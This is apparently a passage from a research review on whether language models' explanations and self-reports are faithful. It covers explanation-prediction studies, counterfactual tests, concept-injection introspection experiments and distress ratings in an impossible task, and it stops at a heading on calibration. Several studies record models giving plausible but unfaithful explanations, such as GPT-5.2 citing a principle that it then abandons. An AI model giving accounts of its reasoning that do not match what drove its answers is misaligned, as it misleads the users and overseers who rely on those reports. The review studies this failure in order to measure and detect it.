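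Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help predict its decisions more than another model's explanations do. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points, even though some of the replacement explanations came from stronger models. It fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Some of the advantage may come from the models' chains of thought, which the other models could not see, but the Gemma models do not write one and still had a small advantage.

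This is good evidence that a model's own explanations contain something extra, but the extra part appears small, since another model's explanation produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth doesn't have to come from introspection. The same weights make the decision and write the explanation, so a model that relies heavily on cholesterol when it diagnoses will probably also mention cholesterol when it explains, even if it retrieves nothing from the earlier computation.

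Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, so their figures include explanations given before the answer as well as after it. They also compared the Qwen models' explanations with their full chains of thought. The explanations helped predictors more than the chains of thought did, even though the chains were more than five times as long.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations improved the predictions of both human participants and language-model judges. Without explanations, the usual mistake was to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, the opposite of the mistake that Mayne and colleagues' predictors made. Explanations reduced both mistakes. The size of the benefit depended on how Hong and Roth constructed the new cases and on who was predicting.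 The human participants also became more confident, which is desirable only when the explanation is good.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can make them worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. For the ten models with a reported rate, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. The definition does not require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of those cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

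In one example, Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Under the same principle, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. GPT-5.2's stated principle is respectable and fits its first choice, so nobody could have found the problem by reading that explanation alone.

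Mayne and colleagues found little sign in the other datasets that models were hiding social bias. When models predicted income, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. When models predicted breast cancer recurrence, a change in radiation therapy raised the risk of a misleading explanation by 83%, more than a change in any other feature. Education, occupation and radiation therapy are ordinary, relevant factors, and the models seem to have had trouble describing how they used them.

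The dilemmas were still the hardest dataset, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. A team that measured explanations only on medical records would not have expected these results.

### Omitted causes and false mentions

An explanation can fail by leaving out a factor that mattered or by citing one that didn't. The hint test detects only omissions, because it keeps only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score on the test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, and readers would learn nothing about which factors mattered.

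*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that counts both kinds of failure, the Phi correlational counterfactual test (Phi-CCT). The researcher inserts a word into a question, runs the model again and records whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful, but after the researcher adds "secretly", it answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would leave the word out.

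Each insertion therefore has one of four outcomes. Let a be the number of insertions that changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, b the number that changed it and did not appear, c the number that appeared without changing it, and d the number that did neither. Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention:

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and the model mentions 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. Then a = 60, b = 40, c = 90 and d = 810, and Phi-CCT is about 0.42. A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, gets no credit, because its mentions can't be used to tell which words changed the answer.

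One weakness of the measure, which Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score depends on how often insertions change the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. If insertions rarely changed the answer in the worked example, the model's score would drop from 0.42 to about 0.19, even with the same mention rates (60% and 10%). Siegel and colleagues therefore also ask models for explanations of different lengths and measure how well mentions separate the words that mattered from the words that didn't, regardless of how many of each there are.

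The researchers tested 75 models from 13 families, and the larger and more accurate ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure. Even a large model's explanation could leave out a strange influence on its answer. Qwen 2.5 72B was asked whether a text implied that an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It answered, with a probability of 99.8%, that the text did not settle the matter. When the researchers described a nearby building as "greyish", it answered that the man was outdoors, with a probability of 93.8%. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which the original text had also said.

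Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trend with model size, because their questions test common sense. When a model answers such questions correctly, the explanation people would approve of is usually also the true one. The trend may not hold where a model has something to gain by hiding its reasons. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored close to zero before any training for faithfulness.

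### Asking before or after the answer

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small independent study without peer review, found that two models disclosed a possible influence on their answers almost as often after answering as before. It was testing whether models rationalise their choices, which might lead them to admit to an influence before they commit to an answer and deny it afterwards. The study asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty questions about quantities, such as the population of Senegal, and planted a misleading figure in each (54 million, when the true number is about 18 million). The models had to give an estimate and list anything in the prompt that could bias it. They named the planted figure 100% of the time when the list came first and 99.4% of the time when the estimate came first.

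The wording of the request mattered far more. When the models were told to list only what had actually changed the estimate, the rates fell to 8.9% before the answer and 5.0% after it. The planted figure had moved the typical estimate by 15% or more for only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model, so the near-perfect rates under "could bias" were not a sign of self-knowledge. The models correctly noted that such a figure can bias people, but they did so whether or not it had biased their own estimates, which in Phi-CCT's terms is mentioning everything.

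The stricter wording produced some information. When a model's estimate had moved at least 15% towards the planted figure, the model reported the influence 41.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it had not. That difference is large, but only 24 estimates moved that far, and the models failed to report the influence in more than half of them. Asking for a list also reduced the planted figure's effect, so asking about an influence can change the behaviour being asked about. The list and the estimate always came in the same reply, and a user who asks "why?" several messages later may get a different result.

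### Asking what would have changed the answer

A user can also ask a model what would have led it to a different decision. Suppose a model rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A doctor might ask what would have made it rate the risk as low, and the model might answer that a pressure of 110 would have. Researchers call this answer a self-generated counterfactual, and they can check it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

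In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used small artificial datasets that contained every combination of a few features, such as 80 ages and 24 levels of education. Because they could run each model on every combination, they knew exactly where its answer changed and the smallest alteration that would change it.

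When the researchers asked for any alteration that would change the answer, the models usually gave one that worked. On the income data, 97% of the alterations succeeded, but most were much larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet). That answer is correct but nearly useless for learning how the model values houses. When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%, because most of the alterations were now too small.

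The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for these failures. The reasoning models could compare distances between cases almost perfectly. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were also stable, and 91% of its failed alterations still failed under all fifty rewordings of the question. The chains of thought of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 suggested another possible explanation, since they often treated the decision as if some other model had made it. But telling this model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

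*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more favourable result. Ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edited each text as little as possible so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

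The 2026 study doesn't overturn the earlier result about thresholds. In it, Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text an edit preserved, and they don't claim that it was the smallest edit that would have worked. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" changes one word of a film review but takes it from clearly negative to clearly positive. A model needs little self-knowledge to make that edit, because almost any reader would classify the edited review as positive. To find the exact age at which its own income prediction changes, it has to know something specific about itself. The study does show that larger models are better at finding the evidence that matters in a text, which is useful.

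Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and matched the passages that human annotators had marked more closely, but they changed the models' answers less often. A reviewer who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have picked the less faithful version.

### Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

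Models often justify a choice by naming something that a rejected option lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, checked such reasons directly by adding the missing fact and asking the question again. The "candidates" are possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, not job applicants.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It picked one film and said it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, Llama chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Llama kept its original answer when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or added either sentence to an option that Llama had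 not mentioned.

The overall results were mixed. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four options per question, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected option on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant one did on 7. That difference held up after a correction for the number of comparisons, but not with six options or with three other models, although the test of those other models was too small to rule out a similar effect. The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence attracted the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had rejected by name than when he added it to an unmentioned one. The named option is often the model's second choice, so almost any change to it might be enough to switch the model's choice, though Rastogi could not confirm this.

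The relevant sentences also read more naturally in their profiles than the irrelevant ones, and the main effect weakened when Rastogi compared only pairs that read about equally naturally. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original rejection. The six models are all small and come from only about three independent lines of development, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

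Two smaller findings may be more useful to a product team. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the facts they listed as missing. A program can catch such errors by searching the text. Rastogi also found that an early version of his scoring program had recorded the option a model rejected as the one it chose in 17% of the responses he could check. With that bug, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

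### Why the studies disagree

The age and size of the models cannot explain the pattern, because Kalyvas and colleagues got better results with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 than Mayne, Kearns and colleagues got with o3. The studies differ more in their tasks, their changes to the input and their criteria for faithfulness.

A single explanation could pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. A reader correctly predicts that a similar applicant with twice the income will get the loan, so the explanation has a high simulatability gain. But the model fails the test of self-generated counterfactuals, because it gives £2,000 as the smallest raise that would have been enough when the real figure is £9,000. When a researcher adds a harmless adjective to the application, the decision changes but the explanation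 still mentions only income, which lowers its Phi-CCT score. Income was only one of the real reasons for the first rejection, and when the applicant supplies proof of a higher income, the model rejects the application again because of existing debts.

How well explanations predict a model's next decisions depends on the task. Most models probably judge diabetes risk from much the same factors, so a conventional explanation predicts the next answer fairly well whoever writes it. Explanations did worst when the model behaved in ways a sensible person would not expect, which is when readers most need them. For example, GPT-5.2 stopped following its principle, and the word "greyish" led a model to place a man outdoors.

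For now, a model's stated reasons are better evidence of which factors it considered than of how much each would have to change to alter the decision. Before an application tells people "you would have qualified with £2,000 more", it should rerun the model with that amount added to check that the decision changes.

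## Can a model report its own internal states?

When a model says "I already had the last word of the line in mind", it makes a claim about its activations. Researchers can't test that claim by rerunning the model with a different question, because they need to know what the activations contained. The surest way to know is to insert a concept into them, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Using a method called concept injection, he changed a model's activations without changing the text, then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

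### How concept injection works

To inject "bread", a researcher first needs a pattern of activations that stands for bread. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. What remains is a list of numbers, the vector v. He then gave the model a different prompt and added the vector to the activations h at one layer, from the start of the trial to the end of the reply:

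h′ = h + α × v

The factor α sets the strength of the injection. If α is high enough, the model starts writing about bread whatever the topic. Researchers often use vectors this way to steer a model's output.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same thing but injected nothing. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and contained a yes before any mention of the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing an out-of-place word such as "bread" and inferring from its own text that something was wrong. In one reply, the model denied any injection, wrote the out-of-place word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then retracted the denial.

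The conditions follow from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is correct.
- **Grounding:** the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails here if it only learned that fact in training.
- **Internality:** the state influences the report through the activations, and not through text the model has already written.
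- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that make it write "love". The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model has recognised nothing. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, since making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey says this is only indirect evidence and that he did not demonstrate the criterion directly.

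### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The 20% rate is for the best setting Lindsey found, a moderate injection strength at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The models usually missed weaker injections. Stronger ones made them lose track of the question. For example, a model strongly injected with "dust" reported a speck of dust. Sometimes a model mentioned the concept while denying that it had detected one. With "ocean" injected, a model said it had detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

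Lindsey ruled out several simple explanations. The vectors were not just making the model say yes to everything, because they did not raise the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also still succeeded 18% of the time when a new prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it was not saying yes only as an excuse to talk about the concept.

The results depended heavily on how Lindsey asked. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Asking a chatbot how it is doing is much more like this than like the main experiment. Models not yet trained to be assistants said yes so often without an injection that a yes was no evidence of one.

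Another experiment tested a more ordinary kind of self-report, about what the model meant to say. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense and asked whether Claude had intended it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, Claude tended to say it had meant the word and give a reason. The text was identical in both cases, so Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. Someone who changes those activations can therefore make a model claim an intention it never had.

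Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the concept. The models often added that the thought felt "overly intense" or described an emotional reaction to it, but the experiment does not show whether these details match anything inside the models.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model hardly ever said "yes" after an injection until it had read a document explaining the mechanism. They also translated the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, but the last two or three layers lowered it again.

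The model did best, answering correctly 84% of the time averaged over trials with and without an injection, when a passage of meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. This prompt worked better than ones that described the injection more accurately. Falsely telling the model that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The model evidently had a signal that something had changed, but little information about what kind of change it was. Some of that signal may have been general uncertainty, because injections also shifted the answers to confusing factual questions (such as whether snakes have eyelids) by up to 26 percentage points.

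*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a much larger replication, with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections and Llama between 4% and 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model falsely reported an injection, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of trials at any layer.

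The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words with no relation to the injected concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partly detected what the injection was about, a model injected with "avalanches" might have guessed snow or mountains.

Three further experiments with Qwen, one of which also included Llama, separated noticing from naming:

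- When Lederman and Mahowald planted the concept word in the model's earlier reply, naming improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Right ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers.

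Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it was. When a guess is right, it is usually because the continuing injection has pushed the model towards that word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their thinking and then make up the content.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence on the other side. After the injection had stopped, their Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a leftover trace of the injection could make "death" a more likely answer without the model recognising anything, the same problem as with "I am thinking about love". Neither experiment settles this, but both support the weaker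 claim that models notice *something*.

Even that claim needs qualifying, because an injection clearly makes some models agree to strange things. At many layers, injected models were as likely to say yes when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about the model itself. At one of the better layers, Qwen said yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it had the feeling of having hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the question about its own activations more often than to any of these other questions at that layer, so an effect remains after the controls.

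### Altered activations or an odd prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting oddness in general. In Lindsey's experiment, the only odd trials were those with altered activations, so a model that could only detect oddness would have scored as well as one that could introspect. They therefore added trials with unaltered activations but a strange prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

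When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected a fair share of the real injections and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen 2.5 72B hardly reacted to either kind of trial.

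This is a strong objection to reading a "yes" as "I looked inside and found a change", but weaker evidence that models have no information about where a change came from. Two of the three models mostly stuck to one answer, which they might do even if their activations distinguished the two cases, and the results varied with the wording of the prompt. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Claude. Still, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a false account of the intervention worked as well as a true one, which fits Singh and colleagues' results.

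Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) that resemble biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate. Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and used the measurements to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

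But the labels largely followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether someone had behaved badly, so the model could learn them like any other classification. When Singh and colleagues built labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell close to what a model would score by always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the model. It also did about as well on labels from a 2026 study of whether a model's activations favour what the model has learned or what is in the prompt. For one of these labels, the classifier reached 57% accuracy on Gemma, compared with 48% for the model itself.

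Singh and colleagues' general requirement is that the input should reveal little about the label and the activations should reveal a lot. In their notation, I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) high, where t is the text, h(t) the activations, y the label, and I mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. No ordinary run of a model can literally meet this condition. The text and the weights together determine the activations, so someone able to do the whole computation could get from the text anything the activations reveal about the label. The condition makes sense only with a limit on how much computation the outside observer may do. Concept injection avoids the problem because the text contains no information about whether an injection took place.

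### The parts of the model that produce a "yes"

Singh and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish introspection in a strong sense. A model also uses its own activations when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that establishing introspection requires evidence from inside the model of a second process that examines the one producing the answer.

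In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found that components in late layers, which they call "gates", promote the default answer that nothing has happened. Injecting a concept activates other components, called "evidence carriers", in layers soon after the injection, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers switched off the evidence carriers, the main gate's activity rose. The model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. Concepts that it rarely detects suppress the main gate less, but across concepts the correlation between the gate's activity and detection was weak (−0.23).

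This fits the late drop that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw. Lederman and Mahowald also found it in trials where the model had answered no. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then it fell. According to Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues could also raise detection by about 75% by adding one general-purpose vector that left the underlying computation mostly intact. So whether a model says "I notice something" depends on whether there is a signal and on how strong the signal must be before the model mentions it. Training influences that threshold, and a model that reports nothing may have a high one.

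In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that leaves less room for guessing. A prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a vector at one of the words or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's first output token, so the model cannot draw on its own earlier text and the researchers don't have to interpret a free-form reply.

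Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six sets of labels, the three models did much better:

| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Llama did much worse than these averages when the labels were digits in random order, raising a false alarm in 87% of trials without an injection. The figures for trials with an injection cover only 100 concepts, drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for an average concept.

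Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved. Each layer has several heads, which independently select and combine information from earlier tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers (3 to 4% of the total), which the researchers call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, help select which position it reports.

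To test this division, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal output mostly stopped the models from reporting positions, even when the router heads still carried the location. The two groups' roles overlap somewhat, since both can affect how often a model reports a change.

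They also found that the gate heads responded more strongly to the internal changes that well-located concepts produced, because the heads were better aligned with those changes. The changes were not much larger than those from other concepts. A model can therefore fail to report a large internal change because the heads that lead to a report barely respond to it.

Whether this answers Singh and colleagues depends on how introspection is defined. Zou and colleagues accept that the heads may be detecting anomalies, but argue that this is introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues had already considered Macar and colleagues' results and found them compatible with simple anomaly detection. For someone who relies on the reports, it matters more that they agree that some models have a real internal route from a change in their activations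 to a statement about it. That route mostly carries the information that something changed and, in Zou and colleagues' task, roughly where. Nobody has shown that it carries reasons or motives.

### Which internal states can reach words?

Injected vectors are artificial. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead studied which of a model's own representations it could put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how a pattern of activations affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

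Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in theories of the brain, a small set of contents that a person can describe and reason with while most processing remains inaccessible to them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, and they discussed the findings with Lindsey while the work was still changing.

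If most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, some self-reports will fail because the model cannot put the relevant computation into words. This is one possible explanation for why Claude misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. Even when a concept is in the J-space, the model may not report it accurately. The lens finds concepts that are likely to influence the model's words, but a representation of love can lead a model to write "love" without the model noticing the representation.

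### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

Researchers can also test for privileged access without changing a model's activations, by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald report that the first model still predicted itself more accurately than the second did. It seems to have had information that the second model didn't get from the records.

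A model may get that information without inspecting its internal states. If asked "would your answer to this question be an even number?", it can work out the answer and check whether it is even. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish this kind of simulation from inspecting internal states. The result is also weak evidence about what models can do without fine-tuning, because the models tested were fine-tuned for the task.

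Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they tested whether some smaller models could introspect about their own knowledge of language. In a second paper, they proposed a stricter standard, under which a self-report shows privileged access only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could obtain with no more computation. For example, a model's self-report would not meet this standard if counting how often a word appears online predicted the model's behaviour equally well.

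By that standard, there is little evidence of privileged access in everyday self-reports. Mayne and colleagues found only a slight advantage for models' own explanations, and Blandfort and Pawar found none for models' forecasts of their own behaviour. The best evidence comes from injection experiments, where an outsider who sees only the text has no evidence of what was injected. Based on their own injection experiments, Lederman and Mahowald, who helped write the stricter standard, tentatively accept that open models can introspect.

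### "I'm frustrated": reports of feelings and discomfort

Models also say they are frustrated, curious or at ease. Nobody knows which activations these reports would have to match, so researchers can't score them the way they score the detection of "bread". Researchers can still test whether the reports change when they shouldn't.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave four models an impossible task. Each had to submit data that passed a check, but the check rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model also had a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning it to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs,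 a tool with a neutral description returned a message that the system was working normally.

None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the models were no closer to finishing after using the tool than before, but their ratings still fell. The table shows the average change in rating from when a model used a tool to its next action.

| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
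| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

In one pair of reports, Opus went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. Five actions later, its ratings were still more than 1.3 points lower on average. GPT-5.1's ratings started at about 2, so they had little room to fall, and the difference in its ratings between the two tools could be due to chance.

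The models chose when to use the tools, so they might have used them when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. That would apply to both tools, so it wouldn't explain why the neutral tool had a smaller effect in every model. Szeider varied the two texts separately and found that the tool's description alone was enough to produce the full effect.

He then told the models that any language about strain or baselines was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. This instruction did not work for Gemini and Grok, whose ratings still fell after the reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for him to measure an effect.

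Szeider gives two explanations. The models may have written what fits a story in which someone has just rested, while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the wording may have changed their internal state, and the reports accurately reflected that change. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain isn't misreporting, because the expectation of relief can reduce the pain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it held the state of the task fixed, but any new text changes a model's activations in some way. A researcher would have to track the activations along with the ratings to find out whether the two change together.

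Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the work is going. They carry some information, since in the control runs they rose as failures accumulated, by 0.75 to 2.78 points between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth. But the failures were visible in the conversation, and a program that counted rejected submissions would have tracked them without being affected by a tool's description.

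"I'm uncertain" is open to the same influence, and Szeider suggests testing any such signal by adding a meaningless message, such as "calibration complete", to see whether the signal changes. A claim of uncertainty can at least be checked against how often the model's answers are wrong, but "I'm uncomfortable" has no comparable check. It can show that the model has picked up on things in the conversation that people would find uncomfortable, which may be reason enough to read the transcript, but not that the model feels anything.

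A model's denial that it has internal states is no better evidence than its claim to have them. In the injection experiments, some models answered "no" while their middle layers strongly favoured "yes", and training can raise or lower the threshold at which a model reports a state. A model may have learned to say "I'm just a program and have no feelings" just as it may have learned to claim feelings. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the J-space finding shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

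## Can a model say how likely it is to be right?

If a model's confidence matches how often it is right, a product can use that confidence to decide which answers a person should review, or when to give no answer.

Developers can get a confidence score in three ways. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes when prompted for one. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the token it gives as its answer. If a model gives option B a 70% chance of being its next token and then answers B, the score is 0.7. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens. Answer agreement is the share of repeated runs that produce the same answer, so eight matching answers in ten runs give a score of 0.8.

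Many companies don't give customers token probabilities. Token probabilities are also a poor measure of whether the answer is right after a chain of thought, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", C is almost certain to come next whether or not the reasoning was sound. Checking for agreement means running the model several times, which multiplies the cost, and the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

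### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N the total number, conf_b the average confidence in the bin and acc_b the share that were right. Suppose a support assistant answers 200 questions:

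| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, so the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

Suppose a second assistant also gets 145 of the 200 questions right but states 72.5% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help staff choose which answers to check. If staff have time to check 50 answers, they can only pick at random and will find about 14 errors. With the first assistant, they can check the 50 answers it scored at 60% and find 20.

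The second assistant lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first assistant's AUROC is 0.61 and the second's is 0.5.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. The score improves with better calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how often the model is right, which makes it easy to misread.

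### How well calibrated are current models?

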